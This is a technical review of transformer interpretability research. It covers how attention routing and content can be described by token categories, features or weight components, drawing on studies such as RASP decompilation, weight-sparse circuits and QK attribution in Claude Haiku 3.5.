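RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, used a version of it to rewrite whole models as programs. Its two main operations separate routing from content:

- `select` takes a variable for the query, a variable for the key and a matrix, and computes a score for each pair of positions.
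- `aggregate` applies softmax to these scores and averages a third variable with the resulting weights.

The initial variables record the token and position that each vector represents. For a first-layer head, one `select` compares tokens with tokens, using the same vocabulary-sized routing matrix as before. Three more `select` operations compare positions with positions, tokens with positions, and positions with tokens. Further operations represent the MLPs and the final prediction.

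Huang and colleagues proved that this translation is exact if a linear step can replace layer normalisation. The resulting program is initially useless to a human reader because it needs a separate variable for every path through the model. They removed every part that had little effect on the predictions and, where they could, replaced the remaining matrices with simple named ones, such as `k == q` for "same token". For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, these changes shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

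The program for copying a string with no repeated tokens shows the steps most clearly. Without the lines that handle the start and end of the string, it amounts to this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos,   k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1,  op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
prediction = a2
```

Suppose the input is "c a b", then a separator, then "c a", and the model has to continue with "b". The first two lines attend to the previous position and store its token, so `a1` is "c" at the first "a" and "a" at the "b". At the second "a", the third line attends to the position where `a1` is "a", which is the "b". The fourth line copies "b", which becomes the prediction. This is an induction head, which the method recovered automatically. One of its routing rules selects by position and the other by exact match, and both content rules pass on the exact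 token, so the program contains no categories.

Some extracted programs route by numerical order rather than by position or matching. In a model that sorts numbers, the routing matrix gives the highest score to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Like the models that find the largest number in a list, this model routes without putting the numbers into groups.

Decompilation succeeded only for models that also worked on inputs longer than those they had trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a program as successful if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, it matched the model's predictions at every position that mattered. Decompilation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model generalised to longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no model generalised. For formal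 languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 on which models generalised and for none of the other three.

The models were small, with one, two or four layers and at most four heads per layer. A whole language model probably has no short program of this kind, because its training text is so varied, but Huang and colleagues suggest that parts of it might. Forming categories would also have helped little on these tasks. In copying, for instance, every token has to remain distinct.

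### An architecture built for extraction

Restricting the model before training can make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, in which each head learns to select a single earlier position and copy one number from it unchanged. Small MLPs do all the arithmetic, and each usually reads two numbers. The residual stream is a list of separate numbers, so different pieces of information can't overlap.

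Training starts with soft choices and gradually makes them all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues then check each head for two routing rules: attend a fixed distance back, or attend to the largest or smallest number within a recent window. A separate program searches for a formula that matches each MLP. For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted program fetches the previous bit and simplifies to

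$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

The extracted programs were 100 percent accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99 percent for adding binary numbers, 98 percent for balanced parentheses, and 67 percent and 2 percent for the remaining two. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

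The routing rule depended on what the rest of the model could do. When the task was to output the larger of the last two numbers, a normal model fetched the previous number and compared the two in an MLP. In a model without MLPs, a head learned to attend directly to the larger number. An attention rule therefore describes how one trained model divides the work among its components, and a different model might solve the same task with different routing.

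Since the content part can only copy, these models can't show whether a learned content part would be simple. They also don't test token categories, because their inputs are numbers. Both routing rules were chosen in advance, but Zhang and colleagues added another, "attend where the keys are equal", for a task that retrieves the value stored under a given key. The extracted program for that task was almost exact.

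### Models with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted their models much more loosely. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They gave the models 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, holding everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

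The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, which are individual neurons or coordinates, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer reads the opening token and writes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark and writes which kind it was.

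Here the two tokens form one category for routing, "opening quotation mark", but the content part has to distinguish them. If we averaged the two tokens' keys, the head would still find the opening mark, but if we averaged their values, its output would be the same for both kinds of string, so it couldn't help choose the right closing mark. This is one of the clearest examples of grouping tokens doing less damage to routing than to content. Although the head is in a late layer, a table over tokens can describe it, because both numbers depend only on the opening token.

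The category still contains only two tokens and comes from an unusual model. Training with few connections may favour a single shared key, and an ordinary model might use separate keys for the two marks. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its neurons and coordinates have to the rest of the network, so these components may also take part in other behaviour. Gao and colleagues checked some nodes on the full training data and found that not all of them kept a single meaning.

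Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. Its first head attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a value that is active on opening brackets. The result is the share of tokens that are opening brackets, so it shrinks as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

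Huang and colleagues extracted a similar program from a model that tracks brackets nested up to four deep. This program also averages over all earlier tokens, but it compares the frequencies of opening and closing brackets with that of the marker at the start of the text. All three frequencies shrink together as the text gets longer, so its length cancels out. Both models use the same routing rule, "attend to everything equally", but they do different things with the average, so a perfect description of the attention pattern would not reveal which model fails on long lists.

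Few ordinary circuits are as small as these, and the models take a lot of compute to train. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to automate this work by having a language model write a condition for when a single weight matters. They used weights from MLP layers, so their results are only indirect evidence about attention.

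The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and found the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python conditions to describe those positions. The researchers tested each condition by keeping the weight only where the condition held, then only where it did not. A good condition restores at least 75 percent of the lost performance in the first test and at most 25 percent in the second, and it holds at no more than half of all positions. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". Keeping the weight only at those two tokens restored all of the lost performance, and keeping it only at other tokens restored none.

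The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a good condition, first on the text used to write the conditions and then under a strict test on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Same text | New text, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

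The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches neither column. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Most conditions test a single token. Some test whether it is in a literal list, like "import" and "from", and others test a property, such as whether it is a digit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't count how many use literal lists. Both kinds define token categories, but these are often narrow. One neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the conditions for those weights divide the numbers further, for example into those with one, two and three digits.

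Other weights need a condition that checks context, such as one in the string-closing circuit that stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. The best condition that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the condition could also check the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83. This weight responds roughly to being "inside an open string", a category that no list of tokens can define.

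## What takes the place of token categories in later layers?

A fixed grouping of the vocabulary works less well in later layers, where the vector at each position also holds information from elsewhere in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later a neighbour also called Sally. A head that picks out aunts' names should attend only to the first "Sally", but even a table with a separate category for every token in the vocabulary gives both the same score.

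A feature for "name of an aunt or uncle", by contrast, can be active at the first "Sally" and inactive at the second, so it acts as a category that depends on context.

### From a category table to a feature table

A sparse autoencoder splits the vector at position $i$ into feature directions $f_a$:

$$x_i = \sum_a z_{ia} f_a + m + e_i$$

Here $z_{ia}$ is how active feature $a$ is at that position (zero for most features), $m$ is a constant vector, and $e_i$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Substituting this at both positions gives the sum over feature pairs from the analysis of the rhyme head, plus terms for the constant and the error:

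$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} z_{ia}\, z_{jb}\, S_{ab} + (\text{terms with } m \text{ or } e), \qquad S_{ab} = \frac{f_a^T\, W_{QK}\, f_b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the head dimension. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same separation between $S_{ab}$, which depends only on the weights, and the activations, which depend on the text. In practice one also has to treat layer normalisation as a fixed linear step for the text in question.

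The table $S$ plays the role of the category table $B$. If every position had exactly one active feature, with an activation of 1, and there were no constant or error, the sum would have a single term and the score would be $S_{ab}$. Features are more flexible than categories because a position can have several at once, with different activations.

Using features instead of a single set of categories saves space for heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense. With two genders, two numbers and three tenses, a single map needs 12 categories and a table of 144 entries. Seven features cover the same properties with 49 entries, provided that their effects on the score are additive.

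Leaving position aside, any term with the constant $m$ at the source is the same for every source, so softmax cancels it. But a term with the constant at the destination and a feature at the source makes the head prefer that kind of source, whatever the current token is. The error terms are harder to dismiss. Each end of a term can be a feature, a constant or an error, which gives nine kinds of term, and five of them involve an error. Lee and colleagues, who split attention scores in a similar way, also had a remainder that they couldn't explain.

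### Why "Aunt" attends to "Sally"

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this sum a QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, where they use it to study Claude Haiku 3.5. In one prompt, the narrator loved visiting Aunt Sally, and the next sentence stops after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally".

An attribution graph from Anthropic's earlier work showed which features influenced which others on this prompt. Because it took the attention patterns as given, it showed that a "Sally" feature at the first "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally" at the end, but not why any head had attended there.

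To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues first identified the heads behind each connection in the graph. A head's contribution to the connection between source feature $s$ at position $j$ and target feature $t$ at position $i$ is

$$A_{ij}\; z_{it}\, z_{js}\; f_t^T\, W_{OV}\, f_s$$

The first factor comes from the head's routing, and the product at the end is an entry in a feature table for its content part. They then listed the feature pairs that contributed most to the attention scores of the important heads. The result is a chain of steps:

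1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from a "first name" feature at the destination and a "title preceding a name" feature at the source, which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr."
2. These heads carry the information about "Aunt" forward, so the position of "Sally" now also has a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature.
3. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". One contribution to their scores favours any name, and another specifically favours names of aunts and uncles.
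4. The content part of these heads turns "Sally" into "say Sally", which raises the logit of "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues tested the third step by intervening on 3 to 10 percent of the heads. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the vector that the routing part reads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change many heads because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' patterns fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

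Suppose the pair for any name adds 2 to the score and the pair for aunts and uncles adds 3. Aunt Sally then scores 5 and the neighbour scores 2, so Aunt Sally gets about 20 times ($e^3$) as much attention. A vocabulary table can't produce this difference. However, an "Uncle Bob" elsewhere in the text would also score 5, so these two pairs alone can't guarantee that the head attends to the right relative.

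More specific pairs of features can operate alongside the general ones. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature at the destination matches a "token after Mary" feature at the source. The "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the two positions also match each other, independently of the first pair. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. The attention score therefore combines a match on a particular word with a match on a category.

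In another case, even a table of features may be too specific. When the model checks whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A feature table would need separate entries for each subject, whereas the rule "attend if the two fit" might cover them all. Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

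They list several limits to the method. It explains attention scores rather than the attention pattern, so someone still has to look by hand for competing positions with lower scores. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also leaves out position, although "Sally" should presumably attend to the nearest title if there are several.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to "1945" because of a "correct answer" feature there. Part of this attention came from the constant at the destination, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a relevant feature at the current position. The attribution therefore explains the routing by the category "correct answer", but Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because the inputs from other tokens were in the error terms.

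### How many feature pairs are enough?

A QK attribution lists the strongest pairs for one score in one text. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a project from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, looked for a fixed set of pairs that could rebuild all the attention patterns in a layer of GPT-2 small:

1. The researchers trained two sparse dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, with 2,400 features each. The dictionaries had to reproduce the layer's attention patterns, but not every detail of its queries and keys, since differences between very low scores hardly affect the pattern.
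2. They listed every pair of a query feature and a key feature for each of the 12 heads, which gave about 69 million entries.
3. They trained a mask to remove as many entries as possible while keeping the patterns accurate.

Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remained in each of the three layers tested. Much of the reduction came from features that were never active, as the table shows. The table's last column is the product of the two before it.

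| Layer | Query features in use | Key features in use | Possible pairs for each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 75,456 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 40,192 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 125,820 |

There are roughly 2,100 to 4,250 remaining entries per head, about as many as the 2,500 in a table with 50 categories. But the feature table requires a reader to learn several hundred labels instead of 50, and the researchers found many of their features and pairs extremely opaque. Each position also had 14 to 20 active features in each dictionary, so a single score could involve up to 400 pairs before masking. The feature table greatly compresses the routing part, but it is still too detailed to be a coarse summary.

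The accuracy is also hard to judge. Substituting the rebuilt patterns recovered almost all of the performance the model lost when the researchers ablated the patterns, but they note that this ablation did relatively little harm.

Some of the pairs do look like categories. The strongest pair behind attention to names was the same in L10H0, which copies names, and L10H7, which suppresses the tokens it reads. The two heads therefore share a routing category but have opposite content parts. However, the prompts were about names, and L10H7 also suppresses other tokens. The researchers also found a second query feature, active on titles that precede a name, that led to the same "name" key, so more than one query feature can direct a head's attention to the same category.

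*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, after further training for sparse attention, GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs to account for 90 percent of the influence between features. These are pairs of positions in a text, so the figure measures how concentrated the attention is, not how many feature pairs explain it.

For single prompts, the list can be much shorter. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start with a head that attends strongly from one token to another. They split the vectors at both ends into the outputs of earlier components, then split each output along the singular directions of the head's routing matrix, and call the resulting pieces signals. They remove the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating softmax over the whole row, until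 the attention falls below a threshold. Recalculating softmax accounts for competition between sources, which has to be inspected manually with QK attributions.

Most of the signals they found used a single direction. Tracing how a model picks the correct one of two names to complete a sentence required an average of 154 connections in GPT-2 small, 147 in Pythia-160M and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Each trace covers the whole model but only one prompt. The method identifies signals that the attention depends on, but it doesn't show that those signals alone would produce it.

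A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and a second test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this standard, 63 percent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is easy to pass, because even a vague description can beat chance.

The signals also vary between prompts. In GPT-2, reversing the order of the two names leads to a distinctly different circuit. When Franco and colleagues tested models on the same task in several languages, the models reused many heads, but the signals those heads received were often specific to a language. A list of pairs from English prompts may therefore miss what the same head responds to in French. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found that heads labelled "name movers" contain several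 overlapping functions along different singular directions.

### Splitting the weights instead of the vectors

The number of features in an autoencoder is partly the researcher's choice, and a larger one often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by splitting the model's weight matrices. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

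The vector $v_c$ determines what a component reads from the residual stream, and $u_c$ determines what it writes. A query component and a key component together add the following to the attention score, before the usual scaling:

$$(v_q^T x_i)\,(u_q^T R_\tau\, u_k)\,(v_k^T x_j)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the components. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance $\tau$ between the positions, which enters through the rotary embedding's rotation $R_\tau$.

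In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire applied this idea to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained the components so that each position needs only a few of them and the model still works when any combination of the others is missing. When they made between half and four times the usual number of components available, the model used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 each time.

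The table gives the number of components in use in the second layer's attention block, and some of the labels the researchers gave them.

| Matrix | Components in use | Examples of what activates them |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 15 | "is" and similar verbs; the tokens right after the first one |
| Key | 48 | "it"; "there" and "here"; punctuation and line breaks |
| Value | 226 | "and", "or" and "but"; words for time and place, such as "December" and "South" |
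| Output | 97 | titles and introductions, particularly of scientific papers |

Many of these labels are ordinary token categories, though this is an early layer. "Titles and introductions" is an exception because it depends on a token's position in the document.

One head in this layer looks like a previous-token head, but it gives only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. That attention comes largely from a query component and a key component that are both important at more than 96 percent of positions. Their interaction is strongest between nearby tokens, so they select by distance. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

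The same query component also interacts with the key component for punctuation, but more strongly at longer distances. This pair contributes to attention on earlier full stops, commas and line breaks in most of the layer's heads. Describing the pair would require a category table with a punctuation column and an adjustment for distance.

The content part divides punctuation much more finely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists 17 value components that tend to be important at the same positions as the punctuation key. Separate components respond to opening brackets and quotation marks, closing brackets, commas and semicolons, full stops, and line breaks with indentation. The routing part groups tokens that the content part distinguishes, as in Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks. The evidence here is weaker because it rests on which components are important together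 and on automatic labels. The researchers acknowledge that their labelling missed the role of position in two query components.

Another pair matches "is" and similar verbs with "it". It often attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which is the kind of mistake we would expect from a category table. The researchers don't know whether the layer is too early for a better detector or the model is too small.

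The decomposition also loses much of the model's performance. When the researchers kept only the components judged important at each position, about 205 on average, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training. An adversarial search could find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal ruined the predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. These tests cover every layer and both MLPs and attention, so they don't measure the accuracy of the routing pairs alone.

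Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link each weight component to a residual stream feature that is active exactly when the component is. They decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small and examined head 5 of layer 5, a known induction head. The head has a query component that is active on names and a key component that is active on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the induction pattern.

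Yet "token after a name" is too broad for induction. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" should attend to "went", the token after the first "John". But "and" also follows a name, "Mary". The pair's contribution is a number for the destination times a number for the source, so if "and" has the higher source number, the pair favours it whether the current name is "John" or "Mary". Telling the names apart requires at least one more pair. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found a component for "token following a name", while induction requires "token after John", and suggest that finer decompositions may be necessary.

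Cao and colleagues also tested whether components have a coherent meaning. They gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one text that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Chance accuracy is 20 percent. For an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, accuracy was 57 percent with their method and 22 percent with Goodfire's. For an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it was 62 percent with their method and 20 percent with Goodfire's. Goodfire's clear labels may therefore not carry over to larger models, although Cao and colleagues ran Goodfire's method themselves and tested only one matrix per model.

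### Which part is easier to read?

Researchers disagree about whether the routing or the content part is easier to interpret. In an informal analysis of layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, feature tables built from the weights alone were generally easier to interpret for the content part. Many of the strongest routing entries paired a feature with itself, while the content tables included more informative links, such as one from scientific research to verbs for completed actions. The analysis left out rotary embeddings and the layer's MLP, and many of the feature labels were poor. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* also describes the content part as likely to be much simpler to decompose, because it involves neither a product of two inputs nor a softmax.

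In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin takes the opposite view, calling the attention map legible and the values opaque. In one example, a conventional 12-layer model correctly predicts "worst" after "It was the best of times, it was the". When Oskin translated the MLPs' outputs into tokens, the tokens formed recognisable groups, such as superlatives and negative words. The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens and ranked "worst" below 44,000th.

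The two sides mean different things by "easier". Oskin means that anyone can plot where a head looked in a given text, but the plot doesn't show why it looked there. The earlier graph for "Aunt Sally" included both the attention pattern and the content it carried, and these weren't enough to explain the prediction. The heads' output is also described as tokens in Oskin's example and as features in the Gemma analysis, so the same output could be unintelligible in one form and clear in the other.

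Routing takes more steps to explain than content. If 15 features are active at each position and the attention pattern is fixed, the 15 features at a source each make one contribution to any chosen output direction. A single attention score has 15 × 15 = 225 contributions, one for each pair of query and key features, and softmax then compares that score with the scores of all the other sources. But routing may have fewer parts to label. Goodfire's layer has 63 query and key components, compared with 323 value and output components, although the query and key components have to be understood in pairs.

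Oskin's solution is to train the model so that its values are readable. In the simplest version, each number in a value vector passes through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can represent how far some property holds at a token. Additional training terms push each number to stay near 0 or 1 or to be high only in a few contexts. In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of these numbers became selective detectors, and the models performed about as well as a conventional one. In the deepest layers the share was 70 to 95 percent, and the detectors there responded to things like abstract concepts or people. Each result comes from a single training run.

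Late values in these models therefore carry recognisable information about context, though He and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn to work without that information. The sigmoid also makes only half of the content part readable, namely what a head detects at the tokens it reads. The output matrix can still turn those detections into any vector. When Oskin tried to make the output readable too, by tying it to the vocabulary, the values collapsed to a constant that didn't depend on the text.

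## Which other parts of a transformer can be described by category?

Categories could also describe part of what the embeddings, the MLPs and the output layer do. Embeddings place similar tokens near each other, some MLP neurons respond to recognisable groups of tokens, and the output layer can search its vocabulary by cluster. But the model still has to distinguish tokens within a group, and most neurons don't match any group a reader can name.

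### Why similar tokens get similar embeddings

Researchers knew before transformers that word vectors reflect which words occur together, as *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) recounts. Next-token prediction has the same effect. Consider a minimal model with a vector $x_i$ for each token it reads, a vector $u_j$ for each token it predicts, and $u_j^T x_i$ as the logit of $j$ after $i$. If all the vectors start small, the model initially gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of about $1/V$. The first training step then moves $x_i$ in the direction

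$$\sum_j B_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{V}\right)$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text and $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes straight after it. In simple stories, "red" often precedes "ball", "car" and "dress". If "blue" precedes the same words about as often, the two vectors move in the same direction, and the more common colour moves further.

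The groups appear even in next-token frequencies counted directly from text, without a trained network. *Context Staircase* (2026) collected these frequencies for several groups of tokens in a corpus of 36 billion tokens and plotted them along their main directions of variation. Colours, family roles, countries and programming languages occupied separate regions. The plot covers only groups chosen in advance, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the vocabulary forms groups or fills the space between them.

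Other results suggest that similarity is a matter of degree. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), models trained on an artificial language placed two tokens further apart the more their contextual distributions differed. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains the arrangement of related words with a continuous hidden variable. The arrangement survives large changes to the words' co-occurrence counts because many other words help determine it.

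### What early training writes into the weights

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what the first training steps do to a whole attention-only transformer. Their model reads each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. It therefore has no learned embeddings, and its routing, value and output matrices each have a row and a column for every token. Three statistics of the training text determine these matrices early on:

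- The bigram statistic is the matrix $B$ above.
- The interchangeability statistic, $\Sigma = B^T B$, is high for two common tokens that tend to follow the same words. Without the $1/V$ correction, its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is $P(i)P(j)\sum_k P(k \text{ before } i)\,P(k \text{ before } j)$, where "before" means directly before.
- The context statistic, $\Phi$, measures how often one token appears anywhere earlier in a text that continues with another, compared with an average.

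In TinyStories, interchangeability links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "angry", so interchangeable words can have opposite meanings. Context links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

Starting from zero weights, with learning rate $\eta$, the largest term in each matrix after $s$ steps is as follows.

| Matrix | Largest term | First step that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $s\eta\, B$ | 1 |
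| Value | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \Phi^T B^T$ | 2 |
| Routing | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\, Q$ | 3 |

The matrix $Q$ uses the product $\Sigma\Phi$ to score each earlier token by how well it predicts the next token, then credits that score to the pair of the earlier token and the current one. In "the pond has a red fish", the pair of "red" and "pond" gets credit because "pond" predicts "fish". Because of $\Sigma$, "pond" also gets credit when the next word is interchangeable with "fish".

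The value and output matrices together have the leading term $\Phi^T\Sigma$, which is the same product transposed, so early in training the same similarities between words shape both which tokens a head attends to and what it outputs. This is close to one grouping for both, except that $\Sigma$ contains degrees of similarity and doesn't sort the vocabulary into sets.

Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the training text. With a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. For this model, the theorem covers only about five steps at the lower rate, far fewer than the 3,200 steps in 100 passes.

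However, the model was still at an early stage of learning. At the higher rate, its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, which is equivalent to going from guessing evenly among 3,000 words to guessing evenly among about 210.

Im and colleagues also removed the predicted term from one trained matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than giving every token equal probability. Removing it from one layer's value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from one layer's routing matrix raised the loss to at most 5.36. The formula predicts the routing weights fairly well, but at a stage when those weights hardly affect the model's predictions.

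Because Pythia-1.4B has MLPs, learned embeddings and many heads per layer, the test compared similarities between tokens instead of the matrices themselves. Each token was run through the model on its own to produce the vectors for this comparison. Early in training, the similarities between these vectors agreed strongly with the predicted ones in every layer. The similarities in the attention weights did too, except in the first layer. The agreement later weakened, beginning with the earlier layers. Heads also specialised sooner in layer 13 than in layers 2 and 24. The formulas therefore describe heads early in training better than they describe fully trained heads.

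The MLP seems to produce much of this similarity structure in the first layer. Leaving out its contribution changed the similarities there but made little difference in later layers.

### MLP neurons as keys and values

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed treating an MLP as a memory made of keys and values. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation used for attention is

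$$y = \sum_i \sigma(k_i^T x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input vector, $y$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which detects a pattern, and a value $v_i$, which the neuron adds in proportion to its activation. Unlike the keys in attention, these keys are fixed weights, and no softmax normalises their scores. Many newer models also multiply each activation by the output of a second learned detector.

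A single neuron writes the same direction for every token it detects, such as "France" and "Japan", and only the strength can differ. The whole layer can still distinguish these tokens, because each can activate a different combination of neurons. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have about a million possible combinations, more than enough to give every token in a vocabulary its own. A layer made entirely of broad detectors could therefore pass on a token's exact identity.

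The MLP can separate two tokens only if their vectors differ. *TIDE* (2026) argues that this limits the MLP's ability to distinguish tokens that occur in identical contexts, and proposes supplying each token's identity separately.

According to *TIDE*, Geva and colleagues found that MLP keys respond to particular wordings or meanings, and later work found that MLP values promote related words. In Oskin's example, MLP outputs translated into groups such as superlatives, which fits the second finding. But such examples don't show how many neurons have a clear pattern.

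*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary neurons with sparse autoencoder features in five models. The table gives some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The second column covers only the ten most active neurons at each position, and the last is for a model with random weights.

| Measure | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Random model |
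|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Splitting of one concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Share of the MLP's output reproduced | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 1.000 |

For the first measure, GPT-4o described a neuron or feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to label 14 new texts as active or inactive. Ye and colleagues report that exactly two of the 14 were active, so labelling them all inactive would score 12/14, or 0.857. The scores therefore mean little in absolute terms, and even a random model scores close to the trained neurons. The ten strongest neurons are almost as easy to describe as autoencoder features, but they reproduce only 16 percent of the layer's output.

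Without knowing their source, one of the researchers also examined 50 randomly chosen neurons or features of each kind by looking at the ten texts that activated each one most strongly.

| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the MLP with few active features. It produced the most readable features, largely because it had more surface patterns. The other three rows are too similar to rank on samples of 50.

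"Surface pattern" includes both single tokens and token categories. One neuron responded to "now", and another, from the ten-strongest group, to "the". Punctuation marks and digits also counted as surface patterns, and these are categories that a fixed list could define. Some concepts are close to token categories as well, such as an autoencoder feature for names of countries and regions. Others are contexts. A neuron for the coast or for recipes can be active on many different words in a suitable passage, and no list of tokens would predict when. The labels don't show how common each of these is, but 36 of the 50 ordinary neurons had no pattern that the annotator could name. (Parameter decomposition avoids this problem in part by looking for components that don't have to coincide with neurons.)

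Transcoder features also divide the layer differently from its neurons. 41 percent of the neurons had no similar transcoder feature, and only 5.7 percent had a close match, as measured by cosine similarity between the vectors that neurons and features write. A category found by a transcoder may therefore not correspond to any one neuron.

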